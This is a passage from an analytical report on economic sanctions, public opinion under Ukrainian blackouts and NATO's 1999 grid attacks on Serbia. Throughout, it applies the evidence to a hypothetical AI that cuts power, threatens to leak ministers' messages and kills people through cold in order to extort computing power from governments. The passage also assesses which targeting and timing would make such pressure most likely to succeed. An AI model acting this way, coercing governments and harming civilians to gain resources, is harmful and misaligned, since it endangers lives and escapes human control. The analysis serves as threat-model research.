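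The evidence is mixed on whether targeted sanctions work better than broad ones. Felbermayr and colleagues cite research in which targeted sanctions usually succeeded more often, and Caetano's analysis found that targets complied more readily with financial and military sanctions than with trade sanctions. But Felbermayr and colleagues also cite evidence that complete trade embargoes work better than partial ones, which suggests that the amount of harm also matters. These comparisons are hard to interpret because governments don't choose types of sanction at random. They may choose an asset freeze for a small dispute and an embargo for a large one.

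Sanctions targeted at an elite may also fail to hurt it for long. Davis (2019), in *Targeted Sanctions and Redistribution*, uses a formal model to show why. In the model, a government cares about an elite and about everyone else, but gives the elite more weight. When sanctions reduce the elite's income, the government can take money from the public to replace it, though some may be lost in the transfer.

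Suppose each group starts with an income of 100 and the government gives the elite twice as much weight. In Davis's model it then chooses the tax on the public that maximises

2 × ln(elite income) + ln(public income).

The table compares a targeted sanction that takes 30 from the elite with a broad one that takes 15 from each group. It shows each group's final loss compared with no sanctions.

| Share of the money taken from the public that reaches the elite | Targeted: elite's loss | Targeted: public's loss | Broad: elite's loss | Broad: public's loss |
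|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30 | 0 | 15 | 15 |
| 50% | 20 | 20 | 15 | 15 |
| 100% | 20 | 10 | 20 | 10 |

When money moves poorly between the elite and the public, a targeted sanction hurts only the elite. When half the money gets through, the elite passes on a third of its loss, and the public ends up worse off than under a broad sanction. When money moves freely, the choice of target makes no difference. Davis also assumes that a coercer can do more total damage with a broad sanction for the same effort, which would make the broad sanction more effective when money moves freely.

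Davis's example is North Korea after November 2016, when new sanctions hit exports of coal, iron ore, seafood and textiles, which were important to the elite. The state had trouble making up the lost income because many ordinary people earned their living in informal markets that it could not easily tax. North Korean negotiators later asked specifically for relief from these sanctions. This suggests the pressure had reached the elite, whereas Lee's night-light data suggested that earlier sanctions had shifted electricity towards the capital. The new sanctions did not make North Korea give up its nuclear weapons.

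Governments can shield companies in the same way. In *The Sword and the Shield*, Daniel Ahn and Rodney Ludema (2020) found that targeted sanctions hurt the firms they hit, but that a government may protect the large ones it can't do without. Others must then pay for the protection. In Russia, the number of dollar billionaires has risen since the start of the war in Ukraine, according to the European business school ESCP (2026). That count doesn't show how people on sanctions lists have fared, but the Russian elite as a group has clearly not been ruined.

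How easily a government could shift harm from its leaders to the public would depend on what the AI took away. If the AI cut the power to the ministers' district, the government could send them diesel meant for a hospital, and nearly all of it would arrive. If the AI threatened to publish a minister's private messages, the harm would be much harder to shift, because nobody else's privacy can replace the minister's.

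### Threats that never become sanctions

All the success rates so far come from sanctions that governments actually imposed. A target that expects to give in eventually has good reason to do so before the harm begins, and its case is then never counted. The remaining cases disproportionately involve governments willing to hold out. Drezner and others have made this point, which researchers call the selection problem.

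Morgan and Kobayashi (2021), in *Talking to the Hand*, explain it with a model that Morgan and Miers developed in 1999. A coercer threatens a target without knowing whether the target is weak or tough. Weak targets would give in once sanctions began, while tough ones would not. If the target refuses, the coercer either imposes sanctions or backs down. Weak targets sometimes bluff by refusing, hoping the coercer will think they are tough.

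Suppose a coercer threatens 100 governments, of which 60 are weak and 40 are tough. The coercer gains 10 if it gets its way. It loses 1.5 from imposing sanctions if the target soon gives in, and 3 if the target never does. A weak target gains 5 if its bluff works and loses 5 if it has to give in after sanctions begin.

| | Concede to the threat | Refuse | Face sanctions | Then concede |
|---|---|---|---|---|
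| 60 weak governments | 46 | 14 | 7 | 7 |
| 40 tough governments | 0 | 40 | 20 | 0 |
| All 100 | 46 | 54 | 27 | 7 |

Neither side can do better by changing its behaviour. If the coercer imposed sanctions on every government that refused, it would gain about 120 from the 14 weak ones (8.5 each) and lose 120 on the 40 tough ones (3 each), so it is indifferent between imposing sanctions and not. It imposes them half the time, which makes a weak government that bluffs equally likely to gain 5 or lose 5, so that government is indifferent between bluffing and giving in.

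Felbermayr and colleagues report that sanctions succeed in roughly a quarter of the cases in which they are imposed, and in more than half once researchers also count threats. An invented example with similar rates shows the difference. A coercer who threatens sanctions in 100 cases gets its way in 53 of them, though the sanctions work in only 7 of the 27 cases (26 percent) in which it imposes them.

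Threats often work, but perhaps not for the reason the model gives. Morgan and Kobayashi tested whether governments behave as the model requires. It predicts, for example, that threats succeed more often when sanctions would cost the coercer little, because weak targets then have less hope that a bluff will work. The researchers tried several measures and data sets and found no support for this or for the model's other predictions about bargaining. The two sides seemed to pay very little attention to each other.

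Selection also complicates the comparison between democracies and autocracies. If democracies that would give in usually do so at the threat stage, those that end up under sanctions are unusually stubborn, and the data understate how much accountability matters. Guijarro Usobiaga's *European Sanctions Reconsidered*, which covers EU sanctions meant to promote democracy between 1989 and 2010, argues that a target's political institutions affect whether it complies before sanctions start. The choice of targets introduces another bias. When the United States and the European Union impose sanctions to promote democracy, they tend to pick autocracies that are already vulnerable, which makes autocracies look easier to move than they are. Nobody knows which bias is larger.

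For the same reason, a record of blackouts caused by AI systems, if one ever existed, would probably exaggerate how long governments resist. It would leave out any cabinet that handed over computing power as soon as an AI showed it had access to the grid, particularly if the cabinet kept the deal secret.

### From a trade embargo to a blackout

A blackout does its damage much faster than an embargo. The rise in infant deaths under sanctions took years to reach its full size, but a person who depends on an oxygen machine may survive only hours without power. Among sanctions that have since been lifted, those imposed in the 1950s lasted more than 13 years on average and those imposed in the 2010s lasted 2.7 years. The 2010s average leaves out the many sanctions still in force. These averages are almost no help in predicting whether a president would hold out for two weeks or six.

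Unlike blackouts, sanctions also tend to get easier to bear over time, because the target country adapts. Felbermayr and colleagues cite an estimate that trade sanctions led some branches of Iranian farming to raise their output by as much as 30 percent. Yalcin and colleagues found that after 2022, sanctions cut Russia's trade with the countries imposing them by only about 24 percent relative to its trade with others, and Russia traded more with China, India and Turkey. By early 2023, China and India were buying about three-quarters of Russia's exported crude oil, up from 26 percent in 2021. A blackout tends to get worse as it goes on, because a city can't find another grid to buy from in a week and its stocks run down.

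Most modern sanctions are also far narrower than a blackout. Since 2003, complete trade embargoes have affected less than 0.1% of all pairs of countries. The closest comparisons to a power cut are therefore a few old and extreme cases, such as Iraq, and the average effect of sanctions mostly reflects milder measures. For these reasons, none of the success rates can be used to estimate how often a government would concede in a blackout.

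The findings about who suffers should carry over better to a blackout, because they depend less on trade. Under sanctions and in blackouts, the very young, the old and the sick have the fewest reserves, and a government that controls a scarce supply can give it to its supporters. The benefits of evasion may even be shared less equally in a blackout. Ordinary Russians benefit at least a little when their country sells oil to India, but a generator helps only the people in the building it powers.

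The Iraqi case also suggests that severe harm to a population may not be enough to make its rulers concede. If the harm came faster, rulers might have less time to organise their own protection, but the public would also have less time to organise against them. There is moderately good evidence that democracies concede more readily, but it comes from disputes in which voters had months or years to react, and an election might come too late to help people who lose their heating in January.

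Sanctions data also record only whether a government gave in, not whether its people wanted it to.

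## Surveys of people living under attack, sanctions or blackout

Russia has attacked Ukraine's power system since October 2022. In 2026, the Kyiv International Institute of Sociology (KIIS), a polling organisation, twice asked Ukrainians whether their country should give in to keep the heat and light on.

### A choice between heat and resistance

In a phone survey of 1,003 adults between 21 August and 10 September 2026, KIIS first asked what would be best if Russia attacked the energy sector that winter. According to the wording in Grushetskyi (2026), *Ukraine's actions in the event of Russian attempts to leave Ukrainians without*, interviewers said that many people expected such an attack, then offered two answers. One was to continue armed resistance, even if some people had to go without electricity, heating or sewage services for a time. The other was to accept any Russian demand so that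 people could have these services, even if this looked like a defeat. Of those surveyed, 77 percent chose resistance, 12 percent chose accepting Russian demands, and 11 percent were undecided.

KIIS repeated the question between 16 and 25 October, when Ukraine was already having large-scale power cuts. According to Fraza's *15% українців готові прийняти будь-які вимоги Росії заради тепла й світла* (2026), 76 percent of 828 respondents chose to resist and 15 percent chose to give in. With samples of this size, the difference between 12 and 15 percent could easily be due to chance.

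These answers are strong evidence against the idea that people without electricity will accept anything to get it back. They are weaker evidence about smaller concessions, because the question's wording makes giving in sound as bad as possible and resisting sound fairly mild. Someone who would accept a modest demand, or who expected to be cold for months, had no suitable answer, so the share of Ukrainians who would concede something to end a blackout is probably higher than 15 percent.

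Opinion also varied with trust in President Volodymyr Zelensky. Among people who trusted him, 5 percent would have accepted any demand, compared with 20 percent of those who did not. Distrust could make people more willing to concede, but people who want to concede may also come to distrust a president who refuses. Even among those who distrusted him, 65 percent chose resistance, as did 85 percent of soldiers and veterans, who know better than most people what continuing the war involves.

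### Wanting talks and accepting terms

Ukrainians appear much more willing to stop fighting when asked a different question. Gallup, an American polling company, asks whether Ukraine should keep fighting until it wins or try to negotiate an end to the war as soon as possible. In 2022, 73 percent wanted to keep fighting and 22 percent wanted negotiations. Gallup's *Ukrainians Sour on U.S. Leadership* (2026) reports that by April 2026, 24 percent wanted to keep fighting and 66 percent wanted negotiations.

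Gallup's question does not specify what Ukraine would have to give up, so respondents must imagine the concession cost (*c* in the earlier notation) for themselves. One person may picture Russian troops going home, while another pictures Ukraine handing over a province. When Gallup asked about territory in late 2024, a slim majority favoured a quick negotiated end, but just over half of that group, or little more than a quarter of all adults, were open to territorial concessions. Russia Matters' *Polls Show Ukrainians Increasingly Want End to War* (2025) similarly argues that Ukrainians want the war to end but not on Russia's terms.

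KIIS has asked about many terms, and support varies widely between them. The figures below come from Grushetskyi and four news reports of KIIS polls: Euronews' *Соцопрос показал, что большинство украинцев доверяют Зеленскому и отвергают "мирный план" Кремля* (2025), and Interfax-Ukraine's *Більше половини українців категорично проти будь-яких територіальних поступок*, *КМІС* (2026) and *Більшість українців стабільно проти відмови від Донбасу в обмін на гарантії безпеки* (2026).

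| What respondents considered | Date | Accept | Reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any Russian demand, in return for electricity, heating and sewage services | Aug–Sep 2026 | 12% | 77% |
| Russia's plan, including withdrawal from Donbas, limits on the army and no more Western weapons | Dec 2025 | 16% | 75% |
| Handing over land that Ukraine still controls | Nov–Dec 2025 | 18% | 66% |
| Officially recognising some areas as Russian | Nov–Dec 2025 | 25% | 58% |
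| Giving up all of Donbas in return for security guarantees | Oct 2026 | 35% | 61% |
| Freezing the front line without recognising Russian ownership | Nov–Dec 2025 | 39% | 50% |
| A ceasefire with no recognition, a stronger army and progress towards the EU and NATO | Sep 2026 | 69% | 22% |
| A frozen front line with Western guarantees, weapons and money, and progress towards the EU | Dec 2025 | 72% | not given |

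Both polls about a frozen front line involved Ukraine giving up the same land, but support was 39 percent when KIIS described only the freeze and 72 percent when it added Western protection and a path to the EU. The questions differed in other ways, so these additions may not explain the whole gap, but they seem to matter a great deal. In March 2026, bne IntelliNews' *Majority of Ukrainians back peace deal with territorial concessions if framed positively* reported a similar KIIS result, with 61 percent support for a deal that combined territorial concessions with EU membership by 2027, security guarantees and reconstruction.

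A coercer, or a government looking for an excuse, could therefore cite an accurate poll to support almost any claim about what the public wanted. To find out whether the tenants in the opening scenario wanted to concede, a pollster would have to tell them how much computing power the AI was demanding and what protection they would have afterwards. If the pollster asked only whether they wanted a quick settlement, most freezing people would surely say yes.

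### Whether hard winters changed people's minds

Since May 2022, KIIS has asked respondents to choose between the same two statements about territory. One is that Ukraine may give up some of its territories to reach peace as soon as possible and preserve its independence. The other is that Ukraine should not give up any territory under any circumstances, even if the war lasts longer and threatens its independence. In the first poll, 82 percent chose the statement against giving up any territory (University of Colorado Boulder, 2022).

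The share of Ukrainians ready to give up territory then stayed at 8 to 10 percent until May 2023, including during the first winter of attacks on the grid, according to Censor.NET's *58% of Ukrainians are against territorial concessions*. It rose to 19 percent by the end of 2023, 26 percent in February 2024 and 32 percent that October. It was 39 percent in February 2025, as LIGA.net's *More than half of Ukrainians are against Russia's territorial concessions* reports, and had fallen to 33 percent by December. The rise can't be attributed to blackouts, because the war dragged on and relations with the United States worsened over the same years. Its timing also doesn't fit a simple link between cold homes and support for concessions.

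The winter of 2025–26 was a harder test, as much of the energy system was damaged by January and the weather was unusually cold. Grushetskyi reports that 65 percent were ready that month to endure the war for as long as necessary, compared with 63 percent in December. *A grim reality and a brighter future* (2026), from the Warsaw research institute OSW, adds that this share had been rising since the end of 2024.

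Another KIIS question gives some support to the opposite view. Novinite's *52% of Ukrainians Reject Giving Up Donbas, 40% Open to Concessions* (2026) reported on 2 February that 40 percent of respondents would give up Donbas in return for security guarantees. UNIAN's *Більшість українців готові терпіти війну до перемоги над Росією* (2026) reported that this had fallen to 33 percent by early March. Chance alone would not usually produce a seven-point drop in samples of about a thousand. People may have been more willing to concede in the coldest weeks, but the peace talks under way at the time could also have affected their answers.

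If suffering made people want to concede, the most exposed regions should also be the most willing to do so. The table shows the share of people in each region who, during 2026, were ready to endure the war for as long as necessary. The figures come from Інше ТВ's *Скільки українці готові ще терпіти війну?* (2026) and Телеграф's *Українці готові терпіти війну стільки, скільки потрібно?* (2026). The last column, from Fraza, shows who would accept any Russian demand in order to keep essential services.

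| Region | April | July–Aug | Sept | Oct | Would accept any demand (Oct) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| West | 49% | 60% | 61% | 69% | 12% |
| Kyiv city | 61% | 69% | 72% | 68% | 10% |
| Centre and north | 46% | 62% | 61% | 60% | 16% |
| South | 46% | 52% | 55% | 50% | 19% |
| Lower Dnipro | 47% | 59% | 66% | 64% | 15% |
| East | 40% | 60% | 56% | 47% | 24% |

Kyiv, a frequent target of missiles and drones, was the region least willing to give in, while the east, close to the front, was the most willing. Exposure to danger therefore doesn't predict opinion very well, and the two regions differed politically long before the invasion. The samples for single regions are small, so the changes from month to month are uncertain. On Gallup's question, the east was almost the same as the country as a whole. In April, 63 percent of easterners wanted a quick negotiated end, compared with 66 percent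 nationwide.

Grushetskyi, who directs KIIS, argues from the rise in Kyiv between April and the summer that Russia's ballistic missile attacks on the city strengthened people's will. But the share rose in every region, and Kyiv's 8-point increase was smaller than the increases in four of the other five. Something that affected the whole country probably explains more of the rise than the missiles on Kyiv did. The low April figures also count against the view that hardship has no effect. In Kyiv the share had been 72 percent in January, so some people may have held firm through the cold and felt worn out once it was over.

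Trust in President Zelensky fell that winter, from 61 percent in December 2025, according to Euronews, to 53 percent in late January, according to OSW. A rally effect would also have raised support for the government. People can support a war while losing trust in the president who is running it, so the risk of losing office, *h*, could grow for a president facing a blackout even if the public didn't want to concede.

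### Whether giving in would end the harm

Ukrainians resist partly because of what they expect Russia to do next. OBOZ.UA's *В який термін українці вважають можливим закінчення війни і скільки готові терпіти* (2026) reports that in October 2026, 84 percent of respondents agreed that Russia wanted to subdue Ukraine and was not ready for a peace that left Ukraine a sovereign state with a strong army. People who believe this have little reason to expect a concession to keep their homes warm for long.

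The inequality from the opening section can include this belief. Let *q* be the chance that the coercer really does end the blackout after getting what it wants. A person who concedes then loses *c* for certain, and still suffers *b* if the coercer breaks its word. Leaving out betrayal after a late concession, conceding is better when

*q* × *b* > *P* × *c*.

For the tenant in the first invented case, *b* was 30 and *P* × *c* was 10, which favoured conceding. But if the tenant thinks there is less than a one in three chance that the AI will restore the power, holding out is better. The president in the same case holds out however honest the AI is. Distrust can therefore make the two agree without changing how warm either of their homes is.

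KIIS came close to testing this in its second October poll. The poll described the United States demanding that Ukraine stop attacking Russian oil refineries and threatening to reduce support, while Russia made no promise to stop hitting Ukraine's energy system. Fraza reports that 80 percent wanted the refinery attacks to continue and 11 percent did not. Comparing these answers with answers to a version in which Russia did promise to stop would have shown how much the promise mattered.

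Expected success seems to matter less than the formula implies. Between late July and mid-September 2026, the share of Ukrainians certain of victory fell from 60 to 47 percent, Interfax-Ukraine reported, but willingness to endure the war hardly changed. However, "victory" may not be a good measure of *P*. In the same September poll, 41 percent thought the most realistic outcome was for Ukraine to stay independent but lose some land, and people may feel that keeping independence is enough to count as success.

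### Reactions to sanctions

Under sanctions, some Iranians blamed their government for the hardship and others moved closer to it. People under sanctions usually face less danger than Ukrainians, and many already oppose their government. Both are reasons to expect them to blame it.

Babak RezaeeDaryakenari, a political scientist at Leiden University, summarises his research in *The Paradox of Economic Sanctions Against Non-Democratic Regimes*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs. He and his colleagues used machine learning on nearly two million tweets by more than 1,000 Iranian influencers to track how their attitude to the government changed when the Trump administration imposed sanctions. Comprehensive sanctions produced a rally effect, even among the moderate opposition. The reaction to targeted sanctions depended on which politician or organisation the United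 States had sanctioned.

These influencers were not the people who suffered most. RezaeeDaryakenari also studied Iranian household budgets from 1991 to 2021 and found that sanctions reduced food consumption across income groups but hit poorer families hardest. Many replaced red meat with bread. Richer households, which were probably closer to the state, hardly noticed. Poorer and middle-class Iranians protested over economic hardship, particularly after 2018, but opposition figures inside the country did not join them. RezaeeDaryakenari thinks brutal repression was the main reason and the rally among political elites and activists contributed.

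The Iranian case complicates the comparison between leaders and "the public" because the public may be divided. A poor family might want the government to concede while the activists who could organise a protest want it to stand firm. In a blackout, an opposition politician with a generator could denounce any deal with the AI as treason, leaving the tenants with nobody to speak for them. Tweets are a poor substitute for a survey, though, because influencers write for an audience and Iranians who criticise the government in public take a serious risk. The study also followed real events, so other news could have affected what people wrote.

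An experiment avoids that last problem by giving randomly chosen groups different information. *Severing the lifelines of tyranny* (Sejersen, 2019), a dissertation on targeted sanctions, includes a survey experiment in Venezuela that compared sanctions on named individuals with conventional ones. The targeted sanctions were more likely to win support from moderates and opposition supporters. Sejersen concludes that targeted sanctions can signal support for the opposition with less risk of a rally effect, which makes it harder for an autocrat to present the outsider as everyone's enemy.

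Both studies suggest that people notice whom an outsider hurts. A regional blackout, like comprehensive sanctions, would hit the regime's critics too. An AI that cut power only to ministries might get more sympathy, at least from people who already disliked the ministers. But people can approve of a punishment without wanting their government to obey whoever inflicts it. A Venezuelan, for example, could welcome a travel ban on a hated general and still oppose giving the United States what it wants.

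### People the surveys miss

In wartime, people may give pollsters the patriotic answer, because telling a stranger on the phone that they would accept defeat carries at least a social risk. KIIS warns that war adds a systematic error to the usual margin of error. Russia Matters cites survey experiments suggesting that this bias is probably not very large.

KIIS also doesn't interview Ukrainians who have left the country since the invasion or those living under Russian occupation. According to Russia Matters, many sceptics about Ukraine's ability to resist have left, and the occupied eastern regions had been more exposed to Russian influence. Leaving out both groups would make the surveyed population look more united. The people who leave because they can't bear the cold are also the ones a blackout hurts most, so a long blackout could make a city's population more determined on average simply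 because the others have left.

These polls rely on mobile phones, so a survey about blackouts is unlikely to reach a family whose phones have run out of battery. NV's *Half of Ukrainians would view peace deal with Russia as a compromise* (2026) describes a November 2026 poll by the Ukrainian company Rating that left out areas without communications.

A rough calculation shows how much these biases might matter. In the October poll, out of every 100 adults, 15 would have accepted any demand and 9 were undecided. Suppose that all the undecided secretly wanted to give in, as did one in ten of the people who chose resistance. About 32 would then favour giving in. Suppose also that for every 100 people KIIS can reach, 20 are missing, and half of those would give in. That makes 42 out of 120, or 35 percent. These assumptions are invented and deliberately unfavourable to resistance, yet most people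 would still be against giving in. The biases would matter much more if opinion were evenly split.

### How far leaders and the public disagree

In its poll of 8 to 16 October 2026, KIIS asked people to compare their wishes directly with their government's policy, which none of the earlier questions did. OBOZ.UA reports that 20 percent thought the Ukrainian authorities should be more yielding in negotiations with Russia, and 73 percent disagreed. The question did not separate people who were satisfied from any who wanted the authorities to yield less, so the 73 percent may include both.

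In Ukraine, about one person in five seems to fit the assumption that those who suffer want to concede sooner than their leaders. That is a large group, but most people either agree with the government or want it to be tougher. In another version of the question, only 12 percent blamed the lack of peace more on the government's stubbornness than on Russia's aims.

The public may even worry that leaders will give in too soon. УНН's *72% украинцев считают, что территориальные уступки должен решать народ на референдуме* (2026) reports that 72 percent of respondents in Rating's November poll wanted a referendum on any territorial concession. We can't infer from this how they would vote, but it suggests that they don't want leaders to decide alone. At the end of that month, NV reported that Zelensky was ready for a ceasefire along the current front line. In September, 69 percent of Ukrainians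 had supported an immediate ceasefire with safeguards, so the president and the majority may have held similar views on this point.

Other blackouts may not produce the same unity. Ukrainians have seen what occupation looks like, and they elected their president. A tenant who has never visited a data centre might find a demand for computing power abstract, and so underestimate *c* and want to concede early. But an AI that had killed people by cutting their heating might frighten tenants as much as an invading army does. Given the surveys in Ukraine, we can't safely assume that a suffering public wants to give in, but we can't tell from them which of these reactions would be more common.

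## Attacks on power grids in war: Serbia, Ukraine and Iran

What people say they want in surveys can be compared with what governments did after an enemy attacked their electricity in war. American air planners have treated power systems as critical targets in every war since the Second World War. In *Strategic Attack of National Electrical Systems*, Griffith (1994) found that bombing destroyed about 90 percent of North Korea's power system, 85 to 90 percent of North Vietnam's and more than 90 percent of Iraq's. It did not push North Korea into making peace or stop North Vietnam from supporting the Vietcong, and in Iraq it may have caused some temporary confusion. Griffith concluded that the only sound reason to attack a grid was to slow arms production in a long war against a country without outside help. In *Bombing to Win*, Pape was just as doubtful that punishing civilians works by any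 method. The two findings are not fully independent, because Griffith drew on an earlier article by Pape to explain why leaders resist.

Griffith gives two main explanations for that resistance. Leaders and armies have backup power, which keeps their blackout cost (*b*) low. They also care deeply about the dispute, or fear losing prestige and power, which makes their concession cost (*c*) high. If both were true in all three wars, we can't tell whether the leaders would have given in without their generators. The blackouts may also have hurt the public less than they would today. Griffith quotes a journalist who visited Hanoi during the Vietnam War and noted that the Vietnamese had lived by candles and oil lamps for years. Few people on the tenth floor of a modern tower block could live that way.

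### Belgrade on 6 percent of its normal supply

Serbia's government did give in, five years after Griffith's study appeared. NATO began bombing the country on 24 March 1999, after President Slobodan Milošević refused to sign the Rambouillet Agreement. The agreement would have ended Serbian control of Kosovo, a province where most people were ethnic Albanians. It would also have put a NATO-led force there and given NATO troops access to all of Yugoslavia, the federation to which Serbia belonged. Milošević accepted revised terms on 3 June. *The Conflict Over Kosovo* (Hosmer 2001), a RAND Corporation study for the US Air Force, examines why he held out for ten weeks and then settled.

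NATO governments did not want to destroy Serbia, so they agreed to attack Belgrade's electricity only after milder measures had failed. In early May, NATO aircraft dropped bombs that release graphite filaments, which short-circuit electrical equipment without doing much lasting damage. Later that month NATO used explosives. The attacks of 22 May reportedly cut off about 70 percent of Serbia's power. By early June, Belgrade was receiving about 6 percent of its normal supply, and most of the city had no water because the pumps had stopped.

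People close to the regime did not run short of fuel or consumer goods, and expensive cars still drove around the capital. Dragan Veselinov, the leader of a small opposition party, urged the government to come out of its bunker, where it had electricity and water. But Hosmer thinks it highly unlikely that the extended families of everyone connected to the regime escaped the cuts. When the bombing ended, prominent members of the establishment were building private generators and digging private wells, which suggests that many had lacked reliable ones during the war.

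### The public moved before the president

At first, the bombing rallied the public. After about a month, people grew tired of the war and worried about daily survival. On 25 April, Vuk Drašković, a deputy prime minister, publicly called for a compromise, and Milošević soon dismissed him. In mid-May, the mayors of Niš and Čačak asked for a negotiated end to the war, and the mayor of Čačak then had to go into hiding. People protested in several towns where Milošević's party was traditionally strong, mainly about the danger to soldiers in Kosovo, not about blackouts. The police contained the protests.

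If Hosmer's account of the public mood is right, Milošević held out for perhaps three to six weeks after many Serbs began to want a settlement. This is some of the best evidence for a gap between what a leader and the public will accept, but its length is a rough guess. Hosmer relies on opinion polls and on journalists in Serbia, at a time when wartime censorship and the murder of an independent publisher had made people afraid to speak openly.

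The change in opinion also made it safer for Milošević to concede. The public's suffering therefore lowered *c*, an effect that the earlier models mostly leave out. In March, Serbs were strongly attached to Kosovo, and Milošević had built his career on defending Serbian control of it. He might have lost office if he had given it up without a fight. By June he could present the same concession as the way to stop the bombs. People celebrated in the streets when the bombing ended, and even the extreme nationalists who voted against the agreement did not organise demonstrations against it.

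In the opening scenario, the tenants might call a president a coward for giving computing power to a hostile AI on the first night of the blackout, but be grateful for the same decision after three weeks. A president who wanted to concede for selfish reasons could therefore wait until the public was desperate enough to forgive the concession.

### Fear of the next winter

Milošević said he gave in because of the bombing that would have followed a refusal. He and his colleagues believed that NATO was ready to destroy Serbia's remaining bridges, power stations, telephone systems and factories. Hosmer thinks a long blackout worried them most, because it would have threatened winter heating in 75 percent of Serbian homes, along with water and sewage services and the food supply. Milošević had reason to doubt that the public would put up with this for long.

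It was only June, so none of the feared winter hardship had happened yet. This fits the rule that *b* counts only the harm still to come. The rule also implies that a coercer can do too much damage too early. Lieutenant General Michael Short, who commanded NATO's air forces in the war, believed he could have forced a settlement in three or four weeks by hitting Belgrade's power, bridges and headquarters from the first night. Hosmer is not convinced, partly because heavy early attacks might have amounted to "killing the hostage", leaving Serbia's leaders with little more to lose. An AI that could switch the grid off and on again would have an advantage over a bomber, but it would lose that advantage if it burned out the transformers, because it could no longer credibly promise to restore the power.

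Accounts of the settlement differ on how much the bombing, Russia's position, the threat of invasion and the terms on offer mattered. The table shows how each might have affected Milošević's choice. In it, *P* is the chance that resistance succeeds and *h* is the expected loss of office from holding out. The last column gives Hosmer's view.

| What had changed by June 1999 | Likely effect | Hosmer's view |
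|---|---|---|
| NATO seemed ready to destroy the rest of Serbia's infrastructure | Raised *b* and *h* | The main reason he settled |
| Russia endorsed NATO's central demands | Lowered *P* | Very important, because it left Serbia isolated |
| NATO governments were discussing a ground invasion | Lowered *P* and raised the danger to Milošević himself | Probably a lesser reason, since troops would have needed two to three months to deploy |
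| Many Serbs wanted the bombing to stop | Lowered *c* | Made concessions politically possible |
| NATO no longer asked for a referendum on Kosovo or for access to the rest of Yugoslavia | Lowered *c* | Gave him some political cover |

All of these changes pushed Milošević towards conceding, and most came within a few weeks of one another. We can't tell from one case which of them he could have ignored. They also affected one another. Hosmer thinks President Boris Yeltsin of Russia abandoned Serbia partly because his government believed NATO was about to invade. If so, the threat of invasion put pressure on Milošević both directly and by helping to deprive him of Russian support.

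Hosmer admits that his conclusions are somewhat speculative, because Milošević was secretive and researchers had no authoritative documents from his side. The US Air Force, which paid for the study, had an interest in an explanation that gave bombing most of the credit. Milošević's own account isn't neutral either, since a leader who has just lost a province would surely rather say that he gave in to save his people from destruction than that his friends persuaded him to.

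### Warnings to factory owners

NATO also put pressure on Milošević's friends directly. On 21 April, cruise missiles hit a Belgrade office tower that housed the headquarters of his party and his wife's party, as well as television stations owned by his relatives and associates. The bombing damaged 14 industrial plants in Serbia, several of them owned by his close associates. According to a Newsweek report that Hosmer cites, Americans telephoned or faxed some owners to warn that NATO would bomb their factories within 24 hours. The European Union banned about 360 of Milošević's associates and friends from entering its member countries and doing business there. By early June, Western diplomats thought it quite possible that the associates would soon lose access to money they held in Greece and Cyprus.

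A source close to the government told Newsweek that by the second week of May, Milošević's inner circle had begun to split over whether to continue the war. Because Milošević seemed determined to fight on, those who wanted to end the war lobbied his wife and political confidante, Mira Marković. The source said this lobbying grew stronger as the war continued, until Milošević was under enormous pressure from the West, his inner circle and his wife.

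This is the clearest example so far of outsiders dividing a ruling group by threatening particular members. The associates seem to have tried to persuade Milošević instead of deserting or overthrowing him. The model by Wong and colleagues doesn't include persuasion as an option. A coercer may therefore be able to use a leader's allies without making any of them disloyal, as long as they want the concession it wants and the leader listens to them.

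It is much harder to show that the threats to these people changed the outcome. The story of the split rests largely on one anonymous source. The lobbying went on for about three weeks without success, and Milošević settled the day after Russia and NATO jointly presented their terms. The associates also had several reasons to want peace, and nobody has separated them. A man whose factory was in danger might also have had no electricity at home and feared losing his fortune if the regime collapsed. Industrial plants of all kinds made up only 17 of the 421 fixed targets that NATO attacked, so Serbia's leaders had much other damage to consider.

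The threats were also badly designed to produce a quick result. As Hosmer describes it, a factory owner learned that an attack was coming but could do nothing to save his own factory except urge Milošević to end the whole war, and he could lose the factory however hard he tried. In Dal Bó's model, by contrast, each council member gets a reward for his own vote. A coercer that could watch individual officials and spare those who argued for a concession might do better than NATO.

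On this evidence, the targeting probably strengthened a peace faction that the wider bombing would have created anyway, and it may have brought the settlement forward by a few days or weeks. There is no good reason to think it would have worked without the threat to the rest of Serbia.

### Ukraine's rationed electricity

Russia has attacked Ukraine's grid for far longer than NATO attacked Serbia's, but Ukraine has not surrendered. Russia's demands have included Ukrainian withdrawal from Donbas, limits on Ukraine's army and an end to Western arms supplies. Ukraine's government has refused these terms through repeated winters of power cuts.

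Blackouts returned to Kyiv in early October 2026 (Murdoch, *Blackouts return to Kyiv as Russia prepares to freeze civilians*, 2026). *Power cuts hit nine Ukrainian oblasts after Russian strikes on energy sites* (The New Voice of Ukraine, 2026) reports that Russian strikes on 2 November caused outages in nine regions and emergency cuts in Kyiv. Further strikes on 13 November killed four civilians and injured more than 40 (Zoria, *Ukraine's grid operator kept all-day blackouts in parts of the country*, 2026). On 22 November, the grid operator, Ukrenergo, made emergency cuts in Dnipropetrovsk, Kharkiv, Poltava, Zaporizhzhia and Sumy. The situation was worst in the Odesa region, where repeated attacks had damaged the main power lines, according to *Ukrenergo has implemented emergency power outages in five regions* (UA.News, 2026).

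*Знеструмлення фіксують у 9 регіонах* (Костенко, 2026) reported that customers in nine regions were again without power on the morning of 30 November. The number of regions was the same four weeks earlier, but it doesn't measure how many people lack power or for how long.

The rationing rules give a better idea of how long people go without electricity. Ukrainian grid companies usually sort customers into six groups and switch the groups off in turn. UA.News' *On November 23, some regions will experience round-the-clock power outages* (2026) reported schedules that would switch off between one and three and a half groups at a time. If the groups take equal turns, each would be without electricity for four hours a day at the low end and 14 hours at the high end. Two days later, some regions had cuts of up to 16 hours a day, according to *Перші морози та посилені російські атаки* (2026) on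 the Ukrainian news site LB.ua, which is equivalent to switching off four of the six groups at a time.

These schedules applied to all categories of consumers, and industrial companies also faced limits on how much power they could use. On paper, this is a more equal system than the one that spared ministers' homes in Pretoria. Kyiv has also had emergency cuts, so Ukraine's leaders, unlike Colombia's, do not live outside the area that is blacked out. Senior officials presumably have generators, though we can't tell from a schedule who has one. But their staff, guards and relatives live in a city that loses power as other cities do.

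Emergency cuts can override the schedules, so people can't plan when to cook, charge a phone or pump water. Attacks can also delay repairs, as in Dnipropetrovsk, where crews had to wait after the shelling until it was safe to start work. When an attacker can hit the same substation again, people have little idea how much more time they will spend without power, so they can't easily judge whether conceding would be worthwhile.

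### An energy truce and a possible ceasefire

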